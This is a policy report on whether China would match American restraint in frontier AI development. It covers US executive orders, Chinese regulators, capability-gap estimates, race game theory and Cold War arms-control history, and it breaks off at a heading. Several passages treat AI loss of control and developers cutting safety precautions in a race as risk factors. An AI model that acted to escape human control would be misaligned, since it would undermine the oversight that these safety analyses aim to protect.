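# Would China slow its AI development in response to American rules? How the two countries' AI regulations affect each other

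## The question, the two kinds of American rule, and who decides in Beijing

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. American opponents of AI regulation often argue that rules which slow American companies would give China the lead, because China would not slow down in response. There is now a fair amount of evidence to test this prediction. China has regulated AI since 2021, the two countries have fought over chip exports since 2022, and their presidents met three times in 2026.

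### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

The prediction changed American policy in May 2026. On 21 May, President Donald Trump called off a ceremony to sign an executive order (an instruction to federal agencies) on AI and cybersecurity, a few hours before it was due to start. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026), he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he would not "get in the way of that lead".

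The draft was already mild, consisting of a "voluntary framework" for sharing new models with the government before their public release (Semafor, *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order*, 2026). China may not have been the only reason for the delay. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said several technology executives could not come to the ceremony. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) relays reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders had called the president to object.

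Trump signed a slimmer version on 2 June. The main known change cut the government's time to examine a new model from ninety days to thirty, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that this cut persuaded Trump to go ahead.

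Most of the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns defence against hacking. Agencies must harden federal networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and government coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Under the part on AI developers, agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days and help the government pick "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

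Under the order, the thirty days come before the developer shares the model with those other trusted partners, so public release may come later still, though press accounts usually describe the period as running up to public release. The order also rules out reading any of this as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance, and it doesn't limit how fast a company trains a model or how much computing power it uses. An appeal to Chinese competition therefore delayed, and apparently shortened, a voluntary scheme that could at most postpone some participants' releases. Opponents might reply that voluntary schemes tend to become compulsory, which is a fair worry, though it concerns later rules rather than this order.

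### What "slowing" could mean

A government that wants to slow AI has several quite different things it could slow.

China could slow the training of frontier models by capping the computing power used to train them or by making developers pause between generations. This is usually called "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models without stopping development. China could instead delay release by requiring tests or a permit for a finished model while its developer trains the next one. It could restrict use, for instance by keeping chatbots away from children or out of hospitals. Or it could withdraw state support such as cheap computing power, public investment and government contracts.

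The argument about losing to China is fundamentally about training. A lead in AI means having the more capable model, and a country can restrict release and use quite heavily without giving that up. The slowdown proposals of September 2026 were also about the pace of frontier development. China's rules, which Sheehan judges far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order, act on release and use. They show that Beijing will accept burdens on its own companies, but even a long list of such rules doesn't show whether it would accept slower training.

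State support has moved the other way. A 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing support leading Chinese developers that run heavy losses.

### Two kinds of American rule

In this report, a domestic rule is an American law, order or standard that binds or tests AI developers in the United States. The June order is a weak example because it tests only developers who volunteer. An export restriction limits what China can buy, rent or use. The standard example is the Commerce Department's October 2022 rule, which required licences to sell China chips above set performance levels. It covered Nvidia's A100, then the main chip for training large models.

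Domestic rules and export restrictions are both loosely called "AI regulation," but they affect China differently. A domestic rule burdens American developers and takes nothing from China, which can copy the rule, ignore it or use any delay to catch up. An export restriction directly deprives China of goods, and the natural responses are retaliation, smuggling and a push to make those goods at home. China's reaction to chip controls is therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would react to a safety law for American companies.

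Some measures have features of both kinds. A rule against renting American data centres to Chinese companies binds American firms, but its purpose is to limit what China can use, so it belongs with the export restrictions.

### Who decides in Beijing

"China" in this debate means a Party leadership, a cabinet and a set of ministries with different jobs. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, not these state and Party bodies, train the leading models. The companies set their own pace within the limits of what the state permits and what chips they can get.

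Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, set the direction of China's AI policy. They want technological self-reliance, economic growth and continued Party control. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and warned that the technology brings unprecedented risks. A decision to slow frontier training would almost certainly have to come from this level, because it would conflict with national targets that no single ministry can set aside.

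The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leadership's direction into plans, and its plans for AI favour speed. Its 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of 2025 is meant to spread AI through the whole economy. The House Homeland Security Committee also points to a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

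The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the main constraint on AI companies. It also serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. Its first concern is what the public can read and see. Developers must register their models with the CAC, so it can delay a public release. According to Sheehan, its officials had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about algorithms in 2022, but a much better one after years of reviewing test results. Much of the detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, where officials, researchers and company staff turn the CAC's broad demands into tests that developers can run. TC260's work also extends beyond censorship. Its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 lists loss of control among the risks, meaning AI systems that act in ways people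 can no longer direct or stop.

The planning ministry (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology favour growth. They steer investment, data centres and the effort to replace foreign chips, so any cut in state support would go through them. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's own export controls and much of its trade retaliation. In 2023, for example, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. MOFCOM deals with American export restrictions, but it would have little to do in response to an American safety law for American companies.

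The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and counter-espionage. Its public warnings suggest that it worries about losing data, technology and people to other countries, so it would be a difficult partner in any agreement that needs foreign inspectors. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China in talks with Washington and at the United Nations, and wants China to have a large say in global AI rules and a reputation for responsibility. It has no authority over developers, so a cooperative statement from a Chinese diplomat is weaker evidence of a coming slowdown than a change in what the State Council funds or what the CAC refuses to register.

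### How far behind China is

The latest official estimate of the overall gap, about six months, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, so CAISI tested it on its own servers. The tests covered hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A lead of 400 points on the resulting scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, and a lead of 200 points means a little over three times the odds.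 The gap in months is the time between the release of an American model that reaches a given score and the release of a Chinese model that matches it, so it leaves out models that companies in either country have not released.

Other estimates of this type are similar. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to fourteen. Epoch AI also has a newer estimate for hacking skills alone. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

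Some observers think the lead has shrunk further or gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made that case in July, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the top American models in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Government testers soon found that Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

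By November the House Homeland Security Committee was arguing that a safe six-month lead no longer existed in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model held back from general release five months earlier. That interval is close to Barry's six to seven months.

China looks closer to the US when the gap is measured as a percentage difference in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a record-low gap of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Score gaps shrink when tests become too easy for every model, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of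 test matters. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of school competition mathematics, slightly above Mythos Preview's 95.0%. On a harder test, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The best single estimate of the gap in overall capability seems to be six months or a little more, though it varies by skill.

### The main answers

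Trump's decision in May rested on the view that China would race on. If American models are six months ahead and start to improve at half their present rate, while Chinese models keep to theirs, the lead will be gone in a year. Beijing has made AI a national goal, so it would have little reason to pass up the chance to catch up. If it promised to hold back, Washington might struggle to verify that it had.

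Others expect China to match American restraint if two conditions are met. Chinese leaders would have to believe that very capable AI endangers them too, for example through loss of control, and each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. Under this reciprocal restraint, each would hold back because the other did, and only for as long as the other did. On this view, China's response to an American slowdown that came with no offer would be little evidence of what a negotiated slowdown could achieve.

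Sheehan's account of Chinese regulation supports a third answer, that Beijing regulates for its own reasons whatever Washington does. China's early rules protected the censorship system, and later ones addressed the labelling of AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses. If domestic worries like these drive Chinese policy, an American law would lead Beijing neither to copy it nor to scrap existing Chinese rules. But this answer covers only the release and use of AI, so it leaves open what China would do about training.

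Finally, China might be unable to keep its present pace alone, even if its leaders wanted to. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Chinese companies make up part of the difference with American help, willing or not. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and an American part. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They argue that today's gap doesn't show how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which is what matters for pacing. The one-year calculation above assumes that Chinese models would keep improving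 at the same rate with a slower American frontier to learn from. If much of their progress depends on American work, that assumption is wrong, and an American slowdown would also slow China without any decision by Beijing.

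## When a rival has reason to match restraint

Whether someone expects China to race on or to match American restraint depends on their guesses about three things: how much a country gains by pulling ahead, how much it loses by falling behind, and how likely a disaster is. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to combine these guesses.

### A model with two countries

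Suppose the United States and China each choose once, at the same time, whether to slow frontier training or to race. If both slow, both score zero. If only one races, it gains *a* and the other loses *b*. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also brings a chance of disaster, such as loss of control over an AI system, which lowers both countries' scores by *D* wherever it starts. The chance is *p1* if one country races, *p2* if both do, and zero if neither does.

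China's best choice then depends on two comparisons:

- If the United States slows, China scores 0 by slowing and a − p1·D by racing. Slowing is better only if a < p1·D.
- If the United States races, China scores −b − p1·D by slowing and −p2·D by racing. Slowing is better only if b < (p2 − p1)·D.

If the United States races, the risk is already p1 even if China holds back. If both countries race, the risk is p2. China's restraint can therefore remove only the difference, p2 − p1, and it also leaves China behind.

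Let a and b both be 10 and D be 100, so that a disaster is ten times as bad as falling behind. The table gives China's scores for four pairs of probabilities.

| Game | p1 | p2 | US slows: China slows / races | US races: China slows / races | China's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 / 5 | −15 / −10 | Race either way |
| Stag hunt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 / −5 | −25 / −20 | Do what the US does |
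| Slowing always pays | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 / −5 | −25 / −30 | Slow either way |
| Chicken | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 / 5 | −15 / −20 | Do the opposite |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer the payoff from slowing together (0) to the payoff from racing together (−10). American opponents of regulation usually have something like this in mind. In the stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag only together, China does best by matching what the United States does. In the third game, two racers are twice as dangerous as one (0.30 against 0.15), so China should slow even if the United States doesn't. Of these three games, American restraint changes China's best choice only in the stag hunt.

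A one-sided slowdown works worst if the two countries are in a game of Chicken, where it is fairly safe for one country to race but very dangerous for both to. Each country would then like to be the only one racing, so American restraint would cause China to race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the think tank RAND, derives a and b from more basic quantities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The benefit of racing is the value of reaching AGI first instead of second, multiplied by how much racing raises the chance of being first. If first place is worth 100 more than second, and slowing alone cuts a country's chance of it from 50% to 40%, then a and b are both 10. The model assumes that one country racing creates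 the full risk, which makes p1 equal to p2, so a country is never better off slowing while its rival races. The only possible games are then the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The report mentions, as a possible extension, a risk that is higher when both countries race.

Much of the dispute over which game describes AI is about the size of p1·D. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misaligned AI a future one. Its formula for a country's security includes both countries' capabilities but no term for disaster, so the model's assumptions guarantee that racing comes out ahead. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage, then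 a race to build it also risks great-power war and loss of control. States that put survival first would therefore face a "trust dilemma", in which cooperation is the better choice if each can trust the other.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, puts the risk of disaster needed to make restraint worthwhile at 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The model above also switches at 10%, since a is a tenth of D. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. But China will act on its own leaders' estimate of the danger, so American estimates matter only as far as those leaders share them.

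### The country in second place

So far the two countries have been interchangeable, but in reality they differ. If Chinese models are about six months behind when both countries slow, they may stay that far behind. Let c be the loss to China from remaining second permanently. China now scores −c when both slow, so it slows only if a + c < p1·D.

In the stag hunt, a is 10 and p1·D is 15. Setting c at 6 is enough to end mutual restraint, because China then scores −6 by slowing with the United States and −5 by racing alone. The United States expects China to race, so it races too, and both end at −20.

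Both countries would much prefer the slow outcome, which leaves room for a bargain. An American concession worth slightly more than 1 to China, perhaps some access to chips, would make slowing China's better choice again. The United States could give up as much as 5 before racing became its own better choice. The model therefore gives a reason to expect China to ask for something in return for slowing down, even if its leaders took the danger seriously.

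The leader could instead slow alone and let the other country catch up. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow only by as much as they lead. A six-month lead would then allow six months of one-sided delay in total. After that the two countries would be level and c would be close to zero, but the United States would have given up the lead that protects it if China keeps racing.

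*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence that players who fall behind develop AI less safely. Players in a game are very different from China's leaders, but the result fits the worry that the trailing country has the stronger motive to take risks.

### Repeated choices and what each side can see

Countries choose whether to slow or race with each new generation of models, so each can punish the other for racing. Suppose both start by slowing, but each will race forever once it sees the other race, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that cheats gains 5 in that round and loses 10 in every later one. If we ignore the chance that a disaster ends the game, slowing is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one-third.

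This assumes that each country detects cheating immediately. If a country can race for two rounds before its rival responds, the chance of each further round has to exceed 58% for restraint to remain worthwhile. If it can race for four rounds, the chance has to exceed 76%. Verification therefore reassures each side that the other is slowing and shortens the time in which a country can gain by cheating.

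Repetition also helps less as the end approaches. If both countries know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on to the first. AGI might be such an end, because whoever builds it first may no longer fear punishment. Abraham and colleagues model this by giving AGI some chance of arriving in every round. When arrival is unlikely, the countries care mostly about the ordinary benefits of AI before then, and they can sustain restraint if they gain more from steady development than from racing each other. As arrival becomes nearly certain, the conditions for restraint become the same as if the countries chose only once. An agreement would thus be easiest to keep while AGI seems far off, though governments may see the least need for one then.

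The scoring in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* shows how looking only one round ahead can hide the benefit of mutual restraint. In any one round, two players who both chose unsafe development earned 2 points each, while two who both chose safety earned 1 each. But the risk from unsafe choices accumulated over the race. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each over a whole race, while two who never did could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk. Safety was better for both once that risk passed about 13%.

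In the stag hunt, a visible American slowdown can be enough to get China to slow, without any threat, because China's best reply to restraint is restraint. If China can't see whether the United States has slowed, then with the numbers above it should slow when it thinks the chance of American restraint is at least 50%. A costly signal, meaning a step that a bluffing country would not take, could raise that estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a visible first move achieves nothing by itself, because China would race in reply.

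### Racing by cutting precautions

Countries and companies can also race by spending less effort on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety they would give up. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

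In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e·n), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Take an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, which means that capability can vary twice as much as the boost from dropping all precautions. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

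| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the danger here because teams can see when they would gain by cutting safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If all the capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the runner-up can't gain by cutting further. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a smaller lead means a higher chance.

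The United States and China are closer to the case where rivals know each other's capabilities than to the case where they don't, since testers regularly publish estimates of the gap. In repeated games, observation supports restraint when it shows that a rival is keeping an agreement, but knowing that a rival is close behind encourages corner-cutting. Inspectors might find it hard to learn one of these facts without the other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capability can get in the way of building trust.

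Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with two teams from 33% to 19% when information is private and from 42% to 23% when it is public. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

The number of teams matters because several companies are racing within each country. A domestic rule that stopped American companies from undercutting one another on safety would work partly like a merger, and could lower the risk even if China didn't respond. It would also make it easier for a Chinese company to win by skimping on safety. The seriousness of that danger depends on the model's boldest assumption, that the first team to build powerful AI wins everything. If a team can finish six months later and still matter, losing the race would do less harm, and teams would feel less pressure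 to cut safety.

### The security dilemma and "mutually assured deregulation"

In all these models, each country knows what the other stands to gain and lose, but real governments have to guess at each other's intentions. This can lead to the security dilemma that the political scientist Robert Jervis described in a 1978 article, in which a step that one state takes to protect itself looks threatening to another, which responds in kind. Abraham and colleagues note that this is most likely when defensive and offensive capabilities look alike.

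American officials can call the testing scheme in Trump's June order defensive, but a Chinese official could see it as a way to give the National Security Agency the first look at the best new hacking tools. So even a domestic rule can look hostile if it brings developers closer to the security services. A simple cap on training would be hard to misread that way. China would be right to see export restrictions as hostile, because their purpose is to hold it back.

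Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They also worry that if AI systems came to improve their successors quickly, one country might act first for fear that the other was about to gain a lasting advantage. Bauschard similarly writes that Amodei's wish to preserve an American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. An American slowdown would ease that fear, but if Washington imposed a chip embargo to make the slowdown safe, the fear could return.

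*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) applies this reasoning to regulation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the prevailing American view the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, developing AI a month faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight, so a country should win first and regulate later. If each power reasons this way about the other, both remove safeguards and end up less safe.

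Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys. Abiri disputes all three conditions. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, which Abiri cites as evidence that a lead doesn't last. These percentages exaggerate how much the gap has narrowed. The lead is still short when measured in months, but a country that keeps renewing it has something of value.

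The claim that rules barely slow development is more important for the payoff model. If Abiri is right, a and b are close to zero for many safety rules, and a country can adopt them whatever its rival does. The claim is plausible for testing and disclosure requirements, but it can't be true of pacing, which slows development by definition. Abiri's argument is therefore a good reply to people who cite China to oppose every American rule, but a weaker one to people who cite it only to oppose a cap on training.

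Abiri also claims that a "comparable, though not identical" pressure operates in Beijing. The evidence includes Xi's calls in 2018 and 2025 for China to lead in core AI technologies, and a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. It also includes China's July 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Abiri accepts that this easing was narrow. The final rules kept security assessments and political content controls. Outsiders also have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

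That caution is justified. The speeches show that Chinese leaders want to lead in AI and resent American obstruction, but not that this resentment led them to remove safeguards. Xi's 2025 call also came with a warning about AI's risks. The easing of 2023 can't have been a reply to American deregulation, because it came before President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. A wish for growth would explain the easing equally well. Abiri's diplomatic evidence may be stronger. In its governance proposals, China endorses responsible development in general but, on Abiri's reading, rejects any framework that might contain its progress, as a country that feared permanent second place would.

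### Who is racing, and for what

Both the security dilemma and Abiri's argument treat each country as a single actor that worries about the other. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper instead describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between the superpowers and one between perhaps five companies. A company that races keeps much of the gain but bears only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so it may race even when its own country would be better off slowing. The single-actor model still has some use for states, because Beijing and Washington can both bind their companies. But since companies may not slow on their own, an American slowdown would affect China's pace mainly through a decision in Beijing, unless Chinese companies needed American progress to keep going.

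Suppose racing also earns r in revenue and growth, whatever the other country does. Then r is added to a in the first comparison and to b in the second. An r of 6 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does the same to the game in which slowing was always better, because 16 is now more than 15 in both comparisons. In that case, a rival's restraint would remove only one motive for racing, and perhaps a minor one.

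Commercial interest also shapes the American debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have cited China to win contracts and resist rules. In 2024, for example, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies that make this argument benefit from it, but it could still be correct.

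Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further and disputes that China is in this race at all. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Chinese development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

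The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, gives more detailed evidence. China's AI Plus policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious national push for AGI would probably require. China's planning ministry has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit a country through wide use, regardless of who builds the best version first.

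Some of this evidence could support the opposite reading. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Their companies spend a fraction of what their American rivals do, but a shortage of chips and capital could explain that just as well as a lack of interest could. Transformer itself quotes a researcher who credits both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition is real but the idea of a decisive race to AGI is incomplete. This fits the public record best, because China is plainly competing in AI but there is little sign so far that its leaders have organised the country around reaching superintelligence first.

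If that is right, a is smaller for China than American opponents of regulation assume. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals gives up less by slowing frontier development, as long as it can keep spreading the models it has. But China's leaders would also value slower frontier development less as a concession, because they were not competing to lead at the frontier.

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it "may feel compelled" to if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. The Transformer article gives one small example from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the declaration made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

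## What one-sided restraint achieved in earlier arms and technology races

The United States and the Soviet Union each tried one-sided restraint several times during the Cold War, and molecular biologists tried it in the 1970s. These cases are a rough test of the game-theory prediction that a visible first move helps only if the rival would rather match it than exploit it.

### Osgood's proposal and Brown's remark

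Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that rival powers could reverse an arms race. In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he observed that each superpower already copied the other's hostile moves, and argued that it might copy peaceful ones too. In his 1962 book, he called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

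Under GRIT, one country announces a conciliatory step in advance, presents it as part of a deliberate policy and invites the other to respond. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that the step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to be convincing. If the rival replies in kind, the next step is bigger. If it doesn't, the first country can reverse its step and lose little. Osgood's own rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), require more patience, because the initiatives must continue "over a considerable time period" whether or not the rival replies at once. Bidgood, who studies nuclear diplomacy, relays the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaved well over small steps will still do so when the stakes are higher and it could gain more by cheating.

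Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, gave the opposing view its slogan: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Payne, 2021), the record of a symposium, gives this wording and traces it to testimony in 1979. The exact words are uncertain, because in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a 1981 hearing, Brown's successor quotes him as saying "When we stop they build."

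The symposium's best example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Its American supporters expected it to give the Soviet Union less reason to add missiles, but the largest Soviet build-up came afterwards. A Soviet general who worked on arms control later said that the treaty had freed resources for new missiles with several warheads each. The speakers were defending American nuclear modernisation, and the treaty was a bargain rather than a one-sided step, but the example still shows how restraint in one area can free resources for expansion in another.

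### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The Soviet Union moved first to limit nuclear testing, saying on 31 March 1958 that it would stop its tests if the United States and Britain did the same. The timing was self-serving, according to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one. President Dwight Eisenhower complained about this and enlarged the American series. In August he announced a pause from 31 October. Both countries hurried to test as much as they could before the deadline, and Eisenhower let it pass when the Soviet Union set off two more bombs afterward.

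The Pentagon thought a halt would hurt the United States, while Eisenhower's science adviser thought it would preserve the American lead. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the trailing country made the offer.

The two governments hoped to check a permanent ban with seismographs, which record underground explosions as small earthquakes. But by January 1959, data from the last American tests had shown that the smallest explosion the planned network could detect was about 20 kilotons, not 5 as previously estimated. Washington therefore wanted many more inspections on Soviet soil, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than three a year. The pause formally expired at the end of 1959, but neither side resumed testing. In April 1961 American intelligence still judged that the Soviets had probably not cheated. But officials were turning against the pause because they feared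 that the Soviets could cheat, and a crisis over Berlin made things worse. After almost three years of mutual restraint without a treaty or inspectors, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

The second attempt, by the United States, was narrower. In June 1963, Kennedy promised in *American University Commencement* not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt, according to CFR's *John F. Kennedy’s “Strategy of Peace” Speech*. Within ten days the two governments had agreed on a crisis hotline, and by 25 July they had agreed with Britain on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the air, under water and in space. Russia Matters recounts that in the following months each side announced cuts in military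 spending and bomb-material production, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe.

According to the Nuclear Museum, the negotiators of the Limited Test Ban Treaty never agreed on a verification system. They hardly needed one for tests in the air, because radioactive debris drifts across borders. The treaty left out the tests that were hard to detect, and underground testing increased afterwards (Gerber, 2023, *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*). Some of those tests leaked radioactivity. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describe a "gentlemen's agreement" that the parties would not publicly criticise each other over possible breaches. The treaty remains in force, but competition in warhead design continued through underground tests.

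Admirers of GRIT often cite 1963 as proof that it works. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said decades later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, but a member of the public had sent it in. So the events fit Osgood's theory but were not a deliberate trial of it. The steps also stopped early. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought American leaders lost their nerve when the Soviets began to offer steps of their own, West Germany objected and an election year approached.

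The Soviet Union unilaterally halted nuclear testing again in August 1985, under Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States, which was developing new warheads, kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests after about eighteen months.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. He said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that the decision followed the first full review of the subject in over fifteen years. His advisers had concluded that such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

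The Soviet Union responded favorably in public. It dropped its demand to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The convention took effect in 1975. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) stresses that it has no formal mechanism for verifying compliance.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and used new genetic engineering methods to make germs more dangerous. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. Defectors began to reveal the programme's scale in 1989, and President Boris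 Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans had only hidden their own programme. They had no way to check, so even sincere American restraint did little to reassure them.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

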